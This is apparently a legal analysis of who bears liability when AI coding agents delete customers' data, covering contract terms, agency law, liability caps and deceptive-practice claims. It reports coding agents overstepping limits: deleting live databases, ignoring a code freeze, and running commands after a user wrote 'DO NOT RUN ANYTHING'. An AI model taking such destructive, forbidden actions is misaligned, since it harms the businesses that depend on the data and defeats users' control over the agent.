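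For errors outside these special rules, UETA refers the parties to their contract and the general law of mistake. The best-known case applying that law to automated trading is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and accidentally cut its own pricing program off from outside market data. Few orders remained on the exchange, and Quoine's software forced two customers who had traded with borrowed funds to buy ether at whatever price was available. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose director had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate, in case the market was ever empty. B2C2's program sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

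Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges held Quoine liable for breach of contract. Nothing in the contract allowed Quoine to cancel the trades, and the two customers had made no mistake that would undo the trades. A program has no knowledge, so the court examined what its programmer knew. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the test was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and had acted to take advantage of that mistake. The court considered the programmer's knowledge from the time of programming until the contract was formed, whereas the trial judge had considered only what the programmer knew when writing the program.

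*Quoine* shows that a court may let an absurd result stand even if no person intended it, but its reasoning does not transfer neatly to coding agents. B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, and the court treated this as significant. The director could explain the fallback price because he had chosen it, whereas no programmer at a model provider chooses to delete a particular customer's database. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines how the Singapore rule might apply to systems that can respond differently to the same input. *Quoine* also concerned whether contracts were valid, and a deletion request usually forms no contract that the law of mistake could undo.

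### The UN's rule on unexpected actions

UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, expressly covers non-deterministic systems, but it has no legal force until a country enacts it. It applies to forming and performing contracts and, according to the official guide, to exercising rights under them. A customer's request that its host delete a volume therefore fits the Model Law better than it fits UETA.

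Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's action. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. The guide lists factors for identifying that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. In an ordinary coding agent case, all three factors point to the developer, although a vendor that chose the default settings also has some control. An unexpected result does not by itself defeat attribution. The guide adds that attribution is separate from liability and does not affect any claim the user may have against a company that supplied the system. So the business could be the legal sender of the delete request and still sue the tool vendor over how the agent worked.

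Article 8, which countries may omit, covers automated actions that the party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected. The other party to the contract cannot rely on such an action if it knew, or should have known, that the action was unexpected.

A developer would struggle to meet both conditions after a deletion. Published warnings make it harder to argue that a destructive command was unexpected, although the guide accepts that users may not readily understand technical information about a system. The condition about the host's knowledge is harder to meet, because customers delete volumes every day and a valid request gives the host little reason to suspect a mistake. The developer would have a better argument if the host could see that an AI tool had sent the request and that the volume was serving live customers. Even then, article 8 would only stop the host from relying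 on the request, and the developer would still need to show that the host had broken a promise or a duty.

Under Article 10, a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking the law solely because it used an automated system, which hurts the developer's position. The guide extends this rule to breach of contract. The business in the invented case could not use the agent as an excuse for failing its customers, to whom it owes $90,000.

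Europe has not settled on an approach. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the European Commission was considering whether to incorporate the model law or use softer tools such as voluntary contract terms. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted such terms for the European Law Institute in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The institute's governing bodies had not approved the May 2026 version.

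### "The agent exceeded its authority"

American agency law does not treat a coding agent as the legal agent of the developer who runs it. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's influential 2006 summary of the subject, the principal must agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent must agree to do so. A program cannot agree to anything. Under a comment to section 1.04, only a person can be a principal or an agent, and a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated. A developer whose coding agent ignored a code freeze therefore cannot rely on the rule that a human agent who exceeds the authority given by a principal usually does not bind that principal.

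A developer who tells the host that the agent exceeded its authority is therefore in much the same position as someone whose machine malfunctioned. The instructions the agent ignored still matter in a claim against the tool vendor, because they help show that the product did not work as it should.

Courts may nevertheless borrow ideas from agency law, and Frankfurt Kurnit expect them to. A user's commands and permission settings could then count as express authority, and a habit of letting the agent perform certain tasks could count as implied authority. This might help a developer who had forbidden deletions. But a principal is also bound when their own conduct leads an outsider reasonably to believe that the agent may act, which is called apparent authority. A developer who creates a token that can delete volumes has given the host good reason to believe that whoever presents the token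 may delete them. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by knowingly accepting its benefits, but a developer who protests as soon as the data disappears has not accepted any benefits.

The company that sells the tool, however, can be an agent in law. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), before the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Derek Mobley alleged that Workday's software for screening job applicants discriminated by race, age and disability. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but allowed part of an amended one to proceed that July. According to Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*, the court found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday and its tools their traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview. Workday could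 therefore be liable as the employers' agent.

*Mobley* is weak support for a developer suing a vendor, even though the developer has also delegated work to the vendor's software. The court ruled at an early stage, when it had to decide only whether the allegations could support a claim, and the ruling depended on particular statutes. Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* notes that the anti-discrimination laws in the case apply to employers' agents as well as employers. No comparable statute makes a software vendor liable for a customer's deleted database. *Mobley* also doesn't support treating a program as a legal agent, because the agent in that case was the software company.

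A more recent case suggests that an agent's conduct is not always the user's alone, even when the user permitted it. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet shopping agent logged into customers' Amazon accounts at their direction. In March 2026 a federal court in California ordered a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the judge thought Amazon was likely to succeed under computer misuse laws because Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The court thus held the vendor answerable for access that its users had requested, and the dispute went on to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. But the claim concerned unauthorised access, and a host that promotes its service to users of coding agents would struggle to argue that it had barred those agents.

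### Can a company say that the AI did it?

Air Canada came close to this defence in a small Canadian case. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on the airline's website about fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. But Air Canada's policy required the request before the flight, and the airline refused the discount. In 2024 Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, found that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The damages were 650.88 Canadian dollars (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

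The decision is famous for rejecting the idea that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", but that phrase was the tribunal's interpretation of the airline's position. According to the passage quoted by Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Air Canada denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, without explaining why. The tribunal took this as "in effect" a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". So the case is weaker evidence that companies seriously make this argument than its reputation suggests.

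*Moffatt* is also a limited precedent. In a message to an academic mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The airline lost because it had been careless about the information its website gave a customer. A customer of the business in the invented case could cite *Moffatt* against the excuse that the agent acted alone, but would still need to show that the business was careless in running the agent.

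Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule, enacted by Assembly Bill 316 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the claimant. That wording covers the model provider, the tool vendor and the developer. A host that merely executed a delete request may fall outside the rule if it did not itself use AI, but it can argue more simply that its customer sent a valid request.

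The legislature acted mainly as a precaution. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) acknowledges that no defendant was known to have succeeded with the defence, and cites Air Canada as having tried it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available.

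Those defences are substantial, and the law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow. A defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly or wholly to blame. It can also raise any other affirmative defence, which would ordinarily include a valid contract term limiting its liability. If the business sues the tool vendor in California, the vendor cannot defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own, but it can produce logs showing that the business switched off approval prompts and left a powerful token where the agent could access it. If the customers sue the business, it can produce evidence that the vendor's safeguards failed.

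The forbidden defence may be hard to separate from the permitted ones. The statute lets a vendor present evidence that nobody could have predicted the command, because that bears on foreseeability. The same evidence can also suggest that the model acted autonomously and that the vendor is therefore not responsible, which is the defence the statute forbids. A court would probably let the vendor describe what the model did, but not let it argue that the model's autonomy is a complete defence.

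Section 1714.46 removes a defence but does not create a new right to compensation. The business must still prove a breach of contract, negligence or another recognised claim to recover any of its $200,000, and the vendor can still rely on any valid exclusions in its contract.

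## What do the vendors' contracts say about lost data?

Anthropic and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, each have separate terms for individual subscribers and businesses. All four sets of terms put most of the risk of the agent's actions on the customer, exclude most kinds of loss, and cap liability for the rest at six or twelve months' fees. A claim against the host depends on the host's terms.

### Who the contract is with

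SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, on 14 August 2026, according to *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026). Cursor was renamed Grok Build at the end of November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). The purchase did not make SpaceX a party to customers' contracts. Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which cover individuals and companies without a separate agreement, and its *Master Services Agreement*, the contract for businesses, both name Anysphere, Inc. as the other party. Under the business agreement, affiliates such as SpaceXAI LLC share Anysphere's protection from claims but owe the customer nothing themselves.

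Anysphere's rewritten Terms of Service took effect on 13 August 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an entry in an online archive of companies' terms. The only later change ConductAtlas had found by late October was a reference to a separate product, Grok Bot, which Anysphere added in early September. Anysphere's current business agreement mentions SpaceXAI, which suggests that it also dates from around the takeover. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 8 October 2025. The present liability clause in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* was in place by May 2026, when the archive captured it.

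A small business may not know which set of terms it has accepted. Anysphere's Terms of Service allow a person to sign up on a company's behalf, but its business agreement, which has a liability cap twice as high, can also take effect when a customer first registers online. Anthropic's consumer terms govern Claude Code on the Free, Pro and Max plans, while its commercial terms govern it on Team and Enterprise plans or through the API. A shop owner who runs Claude Code on a personal Max plan is therefore on consumer terms, even when working on the shop's live database.

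### Cursor's clause on automatic execution

Under clause 1.7 of Anysphere's Terms of Service, a user who enables any feature that runs the agent's code "without manual review or confirmation" accepts all the risks of running automatically generated code, expressly including data loss. The user must also provide the safeguards, testing and monitoring. The business agreement has the same clause, numbered 4(d). ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) dates its first capture of the clause to 30 April 2026, six days after the PocketOS deletion, so the clause was probably in force when the agent acted.

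The clause plainly covers Cursor's Run Everything mode and probably covers listed commands in Allowlist mode. A developer who lists a general command for sending web requests has probably accepted the risk of every request the agent sends with it, including one that deletes a volume.

It is less clear whether the clause covers Auto-review. It seems to, because a classifier approves the command without manual review. But under the clause the user accepts the risk by "enabling" the feature, and Auto-review is the recommended default, so someone who never opened the settings could argue that Anysphere enabled it. Anysphere also promises in the clause to label the feature clearly, and a user could argue that the name "Auto-review" suggests an extra check rather than the lack of a human one.

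Many developers approve some commands by hand and let others run automatically. Suppose the business in the invented case approved a command to reset its test database, and the agent then deleted the live one without asking. The deletion ran automatically, so clause 1.7 covers it despite the earlier approval. If an employee had approved the deletion itself, it would have had manual confirmation and should fall outside the clause.

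Anysphere could still rely on the phrase "automatically generated code", which describes every command the agent writes, whether or not a person approves it. The user's reading seems better, because the whole clause is about automatic execution and its next sentence concerns the impact of "use of this feature". Courts also often interpret ambiguous terms against the party that drafted the contract. Anthropic tries to block that argument in its commercial terms by treating neither side as the drafter, but neither of Anysphere's contracts has a similar provision.

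An individual user would gain little if clause 1.7 didn't apply, because under clause 1.4 the user bears all risks of using any "Suggestion", a term that covers the agent's code and other output. Clause 1.4 has no exception for approved commands. The business agreement makes the customer responsible for its use of Suggestions and for evaluating their risks, but doesn't expressly make the customer bear all those risks. A log showing who approved the deletion could therefore matter more to a business customer than to an individual.

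Anthropic's consumer terms make the user responsible for "all Actions", without distinguishing between approved and unapproved commands. Actions include changes to software and interactions with other systems that Claude carries out on the user's behalf. Anthropic also warns users not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy, which is hard to do in auto mode because the agent can act before the user has seen the command. Under the commercial terms, the customer must decide where human review is appropriate.

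### The four sets of terms compared

| Term | Cursor, individual | Cursor, business | Anthropic, consumer | Anthropic, commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 13 August 2026, with a small addition in September | Probably August 2026 or later | 8 October 2025 | Liability clause in place by May 2026 |
| Warranty of performance | None; "as is" | Service will substantially match its documentation; otherwise "as is" | None; "as is" | None; "as is" |
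| Lost data and consequential loss | Excludes consequential loss and lost profits, without naming data | Excludes consequential loss, and lost data, revenue and profits even if direct | Excludes all damages, even direct ones | Excludes consequential loss, "including" lost data, revenue and profits |
| Cap | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees |
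| Backups | User should keep copies in case the service changes | Customer must keep backups | No stated duty | No stated duty |
| Vendor's indemnity to customer | None | Intellectual property claims | None | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer's indemnity to vendor | Misuse, breach of the terms or the law, claims over inputs | Intellectual property claims over its data, use that breaches the agreement | Any use of the service or its actions, among other things | Claims over its inputs, use that breaks certain policies |
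| Where disputes go | Texas courts | Texas courts, without a jury | San Francisco courts | Arbitration |
| Class action waiver | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The warranty in Cursor's business agreement is the most useful promise in the table. Anysphere defines "documentation" to include its user guides, so if Cursor's documented protection against deleting files was on and failed, the business could point to a specific broken promise. Its claim would be weaker if the classifier approved a bad command, because Cursor's guide warns that the classifier makes mistakes. Anysphere gives no warranty for beta features and accepts no liability for them. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for its own beta services to the lesser of $1,000 and 12 months' fees.

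If the business proved a breach, Anysphere could still refuse to pay even the $20,000 restoration bill, because the business agreement excludes lost data "whether direct or indirect". The business might reply that the bill is a repair cost rather than a loss of data, but the wording favours Anysphere.

Anthropic's commercial exclusion is less clear because it covers consequential and indirect damages, "including" lost data. That could mean all lost data, or only lost data that counts as an indirect loss. Under the second reading, the business could claim the cost of restoring the data as a direct loss, up to the cap. The consumer exclusion covers every kind of damages, so the consumer cap matters only if a court refuses to apply the exclusion in full.

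Cursor's business agreement requires customers to back up only "Customer Data", meaning material that the customer submits or transmits to Anysphere's service. A database on another company's servers may not qualify, at least for records the agent never read. Anysphere could still blame the customer for not having a backup.

The business agreement lifts the cap if Anysphere was grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct, but it does not lift the separate exclusion of lost data. If a court applied both clauses as written, the business could prove gross negligence, escape the $480 limit and still recover nothing for its data. Anthropic's commercial terms make no exception for gross negligence.

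Switching vendors may not help. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* reports that 285 of the 352 platforms it tracks have this type of clause. The category is broad, however, and includes Netflix's disclaimer for interruptions to its streaming service.

### Indemnities mostly protect against copyright and patent claims

Both vendors promise to indemnify their business customers, but only against claims that the product or its output infringes someone's intellectual property, for example by copying code. The indemnity would not pay any of the $90,000 that the invented business owes its customers because of the deletion.

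Some of the customer's promises to the vendor are much wider. Anthropic's consumer terms require users to cover, without a cap, Anthropic's losses and legal fees from any use of the service or any action the service takes. If the business ran Claude Code on a Max plan and one of its customers sued Anthropic over missing records, Anthropic could ask the business to pay. The indemnity in the commercial terms is narrower and would probably not cover such a claim unless the claim related to the business's own data or to prohibited use.

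Cursor's business agreement also bars customers from sending Anysphere information that has special legal protection, such as health records or payment card data. An agent working on a live database could easily send such data. A customer that breaks this rule loses the cap on its own liability and may have to indemnify Anysphere if a third party sues over the breach.

### Where and when the customer can sue

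Anysphere's customers must sue in Wichita County or Tarrant County, Texas. They have one year to bring a federal claim and two years to bring a state-law claim, which would include ordinary contract and negligence claims. The previous terms, in effect since January 2026, required arbitration, according to ConductAtlas. Anysphere wrote the Texas clause to also cover disputes over earlier events, so it could try to apply the clause to the PocketOS deletion. In the business agreement, the Texas clause conflicts with a clause that exempts existing disputes from later updates.

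The class-action waiver matters most when one fault harms many users in the same way, as the $HOME fault did in Codex. If Cursor had a similar fault, each user would have to bring a separate claim for a few hundred dollars, which would seldom be worth a lawyer's time.

### The contract between tool vendor and model provider

A small tool vendor that builds its product on Anthropic's models accepts Anthropic's commercial terms by default. Under those terms, the vendor must judge when the model's output needs human review and must warn its users to check factual statements. If the vendor claims against Anthropic, the same exclusion of lost data applies, and it can recover no more than the fees it paid Anthropic in the previous 12 months.

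Large vendors often negotiate their own contracts. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) disclosed that OpenAI supplied models to Cursor under a custom agreement, which OpenAI could cancel for a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI gave notice in August, but Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) reported that it has since agreed a new deal with SpaceX that keeps its models in the product. OpenAI's announcement covered access to the models but not who pays if one of them destroys a customer's data.

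The developer usually cannot enforce either kind of contract, but being an outsider helps it in one respect. In its business agreement, Anysphere disclaims warranties on behalf of its model providers, but it extends its caps and exclusions of loss only to its affiliates and gives other outsiders no rights under the agreement. A developer who used a Claude model through Cursor, without an Anthropic account, could therefore sue Anthropic in negligence without being limited by Anysphere's $480 cap.

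But if Anysphere's affiliate SpaceXAI made the model, the two companies share one liability cap, so the developer could recover no more than $480 from them together. The choice of model can therefore affect whom it is worth suing. The renamed tool still offers models from Anthropic and Google, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

### What the invented business could recover

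The business has paid $40 a month for at least a year. Under a 12-month cap it can recover at most $480, or 0.24 percent of its $200,000 loss. A six-month cap reduces that to $240, or 0.12 percent. If it had subscribed only two months before the deletion and paid $80, it could recover up to $100 under Cursor's individual terms, where the cap is never below $100, but only up to $80 under the business agreement. The exclusions could reduce any of these amounts to nothing.

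A larger customer may be able to negotiate a separate cap for data loss in an order form, which takes priority over Anysphere's standard business agreement. A higher cap alone might make no difference, because the exclusion of lost data would still apply. The customer would also need to change that exclusion and, if it planned to let commands run automatically, limit clause 4(d).

| Terms agreed | Most the business could recover | Share of the $200,000 |
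|---|---|---|
| Standard 12-month cap | $480 | 0.24% |
| Cap of ten times annual fees, all losses recoverable | $4,800 | 2.4% |
| Cap of $100,000, only restoration costs recoverable | $20,000 | 10% |
| Cap of $100,000, all losses recoverable | $100,000 | 50% |
| Cap of $200,000, all losses recoverable | $200,000 | 100% |

Caps set as a multiple of fees give little protection to a customer on a cheap plan. The business would need a cap of about 417 times its annual fees to cover the whole loss. Even a $100,000 cap equals about 208 years of this customer's subscription. If one such customer in a thousand made a full claim each year, the claims would cost the vendor an average of $100 per customer, or about a fifth of the annual fee. A vendor might accept that risk to win a large account, but it has little reason to negotiate over a $40-a-month subscription.

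## When will a court refuse to apply those contract terms?

If a court set aside the vendor's liability cap and its exclusion of lost data, the claim in the invented case would rise from at most $480 to as much as $200,000. The business would still have to prove that the vendor broke a promise or a legal duty. American courts generally let parties divide risk as they choose, and make exceptions mainly when a term is oppressive or the seller behaved very badly. The exceptions vary by state, so the result may differ between Anysphere, which chose Texas law for its terms, and Anthropic, which sends consumer disputes to San Francisco.

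### Unconscionability

A court can refuse to enforce a term that was unconscionable when the parties agreed to it. The customer normally has to show both an unfair process, such as hidden wording or no chance to negotiate, and an unfairly one-sided result. In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other.

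In *A&M Produce v. FMC* (1982), a farming company bought a machine to sort tomatoes by weight, but it was too slow for the harvest. A California appeal court refused to enforce FMC's disclaimer of warranties and its exclusion of consequential damages. Both were on the back of FMC's standard form, and FMC knew much more than the buyer about what the machine could do. In 2012, another California appeal court upheld an exclusion of lost profits in a dispute over a study of food disinfection equipment. The California Supreme Court cited the 2012 case in *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc* (Liu, 2025) for the rule that principles such as unconscionability govern these clauses when the claim is purely for breach of contract.

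The business in the invented case signed up online and could not negotiate. But it could hardly claim surprise, because Anysphere prints its cap in capitals and asks users at the start to read the liability section. Courts also judge fairness as of the day the contract was made, when the vendor knew only that it was selling a $40 subscription. The vendor knows more about how its agent fails, as FMC did about its machine, but the business knows more about its own database and backups. The business's best argument is that "as is" terms, an assumption of all risks and a tiny cap together leave it with no real remedy if the product fails. That could persuade a court if the customer were a consumer, but courts seldom refuse to enforce such terms against a business.

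### Gross negligence and deliberate harm

New York's leading case, *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp* (Kaye, 1992), concerns a fire alarm company, Holmes Protection, that monitored a 42-storey Manhattan skyscraper. A building engineer phoned to have the alarm service switched back on, unaware that Holmes had already done so. The dispatcher misunderstood, assumed the engineer wanted the service off, and ignored the fire signals that arrived minutes later. The owner claimed more than $7 million, although the contract limited Holmes's liability to $250 or less. The state's highest court held that the contract would not protect Holmes if it had been grossly negligent, and left that question for trial.

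To count as gross negligence in New York, conduct must "smack" of intentional wrongdoing or show reckless indifference to other people's rights. Ciparick (2012), in *Abacus Fed. Sav. Bank v ADT Sec. Servs., Inc*, applied this standard to a burglary in which thieves cut into a bank vault and took almost $590,000 of the bank's cash. The bank alleged that its two alarm companies had known for weeks or months that their equipment was malfunctioning and had told nobody at the branch. The court held that this would be gross negligence if proved, and revived the contract claim against ADT despite a $250 liability cap. It distinguished an earlier case in which a fur dealer had complained only of too few sensors and a missed inspection, which amounted to ordinary negligence.

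A vendor of coding agents would resemble ADT if it knew that a particular safeguard was failing and kept quiet. Crane reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee publicly acknowledged a "critical bug" in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. A user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent kept running commands. Cursor's own forum contains other warnings. In *There seems to be a safety issue*, kev_rm reported that an agent in a July 2025 version had finished some work and then run a "test" outside test mode. In *How do I stop cursor agent from deleting my database*, a user without a backup asked for better safeguards.

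These reports help to prove what Anysphere knew, but not that it concealed anything. In May 2026, Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls* warned that with automatic approval switched on, "agents might run destructive commands without your knowledge". A vendor that publishes such a warning is hard to compare with an alarm company that stayed silent. The comparison would be closer if a vendor had traced a specific fault and left customers exposed to it without telling them. OpenAI did trace the fault behind the $HOME deletions, but it explained the fault within a week of the first widely read complaint.

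New York's highest court has since narrowed the rule for contract claims. Gross negligence now defeats only clauses that remove liability altogether or limit it to a nominal sum, which favours small customers. A $480 cap on a $200,000 loss looks nominal, but a company that pays $500,000 a year and has a cap of 12 months' fees would find it much harder to argue that its cap is nominal.

Section 1668 of California's Civil Code bars contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury to others, or violations of law. In the 2025 case, New England Country Foods had hired VanLaw to make a barbecue sauce for the grocery chain Trader Joe's, and alleged that VanLaw secretly offered to copy the sauce and sell it to Trader Joe's directly. The contract excluded lost profits and capped other damages. Liu held that a party can neither exclude nor limit its damages for wilful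 injury, even if both sides are businesses that bargained over the clause. Liu also confirmed that a contract cannot excuse gross negligence. A contract can sometimes excuse ordinary negligence, unless the service affects the public interest.

An agent's deletion of data will rarely count as wilful injury by the vendor, because no vendor wants its customers' data destroyed, and a plan the model writes to delete a database is not the vendor's intention. Gross negligence is the more realistic allegation, and Delta Air Lines made it when it sued the security company CrowdStrike over a faulty update. In California, however, section 1668 does not apply to a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one, so the business would need a tort claim based on a duty independent of the contract. In New York, the bank's allegation of gross negligence freed its contract claim from the cap even though it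 had no separate tort claim.

Texas law, which governs Anysphere's contracts, is less settled. In *Zachry Construction v. Port of Houston Authority* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court refused to let a clause barring damages for delay protect an owner that had deliberately interfered with its contractor's work. Texas appeals courts have disagreed about whether a contract can excuse gross negligence in advance. Anysphere's business agreement already exempts gross negligence from its liability cap, so the dispute would be over the separate clause excluding liability for lost data.

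### When the promised remedy fails

A buyer can also overcome a limit under section 2-719 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that governs sales of goods in nearly every state. The section lets a seller replace the buyer's usual rights with a narrower remedy, such as repair. The buyer regains those rights if the remedy fails "of its essential purpose", typically because the seller cannot fix the product.

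In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1980), the seller of a computer system promised to correct errors but excluded consequential damages. More than a year later, much of the system still did not work. A federal appeals court held that the repair remedy had failed but enforced the exclusion, which it treated as a separate bargain. Chatlos, the buyer, eventually recovered about $202,000 in direct loss on a system that had cost about $46,000. By the same reasoning, the business in the invented case might recover its $20,000 restoration bill but not its lost revenue. Even recovering the restoration bill is doubtful, because Anysphere's individual terms contain no repair promise that could fail, and they include a clause preserving the cap if any limited remedy fails.

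It is also unclear whether the Code applies to coding agents, because its sales rules cover "goods", meaning movable things. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court treated software as goods, but it had in mind programs supplied on disks. A customer of hosted software receives access rather than a copy, which looks more like a service. Cursor combines the two. Its agents run on the user's machine by default, according to the later version of Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls*, while the models usually run on remote servers. Courts often ask which part of a mixed contract predominates. A vendor would argue that the service does, because the customer pays every month for the model's work and the downloaded program is of little use without it.

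### Safety marketing as a promise

A seller can give an express warranty without using the word "warranty". Under section 2-313 of the Code, a factual statement or promise about the goods is enough if it becomes part of the basis of the bargain. Praise and opinion do not count. A promise about a service can also bind the seller under ordinary contract law.

Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as saying that "Destructive Guardrails" "can stop" commands that might alter or destroy production environments. The phrase does not appear in the later version of *LLM Safety and Controls* or in the September 2026 version of Cursor's *Agent Security*, the guides closest to the subject. A claimant would therefore need a dated copy of the original page to prove its exact wording and show that the customer could have seen it before buying.

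Anysphere would probably answer that "can stop" describes an option the customer must set up. Cursor's *Hooks* explains how users can write scripts that check a command and block it before it runs. If such a script crashes, the command goes ahead unless the user has changed a setting. Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* describes a "shared responsibility" in which customers configure the controls on their agents. Cursor also calls written rules, which PocketOS relied on, "suggestions, not guarantees". If these qualifications were published when the customer bought the product, they would make the phrase a weak basis for a claim, even though an ordinary buyer might expect a guardrail to be in place already.

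Cursor's statements about manual approval are more specific. In 2025, Cursor's *Agent Security* said that sensitive actions need manual approval by default, and it set out to explain what users "can expect". The September 2026 version still said that terminal commands need approval by default, but Auto-review, which can run a command without asking anyone, had been the default since May. *LLM Safety and Controls* contains both statements. A business that kept the default settings and lost its database without seeing a prompt could point to a false statement of fact. Its best claim would be under the documentation warranty in Anysphere's business agreement.

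Cursor also states that agents "cannot make arbitrary network requests with default settings", but the PocketOS agent sent one through a terminal command. Anysphere could reply that the statement concerns Cursor's built-in web tools, and that customers should read the guides together. For PocketOS, the answer may depend on the run mode it used. The deletion happened in April, before Auto-review became the default. If PocketOS had kept manual approval on, either someone approved the request or the safeguard failed. If it had turned manual approval off, it could not rely on the promise of approval by default.

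Proving a breach of warranty does not remove the cap, so the business might still recover only $480. It has a better chance of escaping the cap by claiming misrepresentation. It would have to show that a false statement of fact persuaded it to buy and, for fraud, that the vendor knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. In an older California case that Liu discusses, a company sold tomato seeds as an early-ripening variety although it knew that late-ripening seeds were mixed in. The growers lost half a field, and the court refused to limit their damages to the price of the seeds. A vendor would be in a similar position if it kept selling Plan Mode as read-only after learning that it was not, but not if it promptly admitted and fixed the bug.

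Anysphere describes its terms as the "entire and exclusive" agreement, which makes it harder to treat a marketing page as a contractual promise but does not necessarily prevent a fraud claim. In *Italian Cowboy Partners v. Prudential* (2011), the Texas Supreme Court held that a standard clause of this kind does not bar a fraud claim unless the customer also clearly disclaims reliance on what the seller said. Anysphere's users agree not to rely on the agent's output "as a source of truth", but they make no similar promise about Anysphere's marketing.

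### Deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive claims under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. The FTC can order a company to stop making such claims, but customers cannot sue under section 5. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling also reduced the FTC's power to win money for them.

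State law may be more useful, and Anysphere's choice of Texas law could work against the company. The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act lets most businesses with assets below $25 million sue as consumers when a seller claims its product has features it lacks, if they relied on the claim and it caused their loss. A customer that wins recovers its economic loss and legal fees, and a court can award up to three times the loss if the seller acted knowingly. The invented business could then be awarded $600,000.

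A customer can waive the protection of the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act only in a signed document, with a lawyer's advice and without a significantly weaker bargaining position. A liability cap accepted by clicking a button would probably not meet those conditions. However, in *Southwestern Bell v. FDP* (1991), the Texas Supreme Court allowed a contract to limit damages for breach of warranty under the act, so a customer would have a stronger case against the cap by claiming misrepresentation. A customer outside Texas could argue that the act still applies because Anysphere's terms apply Texas law to disputes based on "contract, tort, statute, common law, or otherwise".

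### British controls on unfair terms

In the United Kingdom, when a supplier deals with a business on the supplier's own written standard terms, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets it rely on a liability cap only if it proves that the cap was reasonable when the parties made the contract. Judges consider bargaining power, whether the customer knew of the cap, and whether the supplier had the resources or insurance to pay more.

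A faulty program supplied by International Computers led St Albans council to overestimate its taxpaying population and set its local tax too low. The contract capped damages at £100,000 against a loss of about £1.3 million, although the supplier had £50 million of insurance. In 1996 the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that the cap was unreasonable. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the same court upheld a cap equal to the price of a software system, because the buyer was an experienced business that had negotiated with equal bargaining power.

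The invented business's position is closer to the one in St Albans, since it had no power to negotiate. The vendor would emphasise the low price and the customer's ability to keep backups. But a British business may never get to make that argument, because it accepted Texas law. The 1977 Act overrides a foreign choice of law only if the clause appears to have been imposed wholly or mainly to evade the Act, and an American company has ordinary reasons to prefer its own courts.

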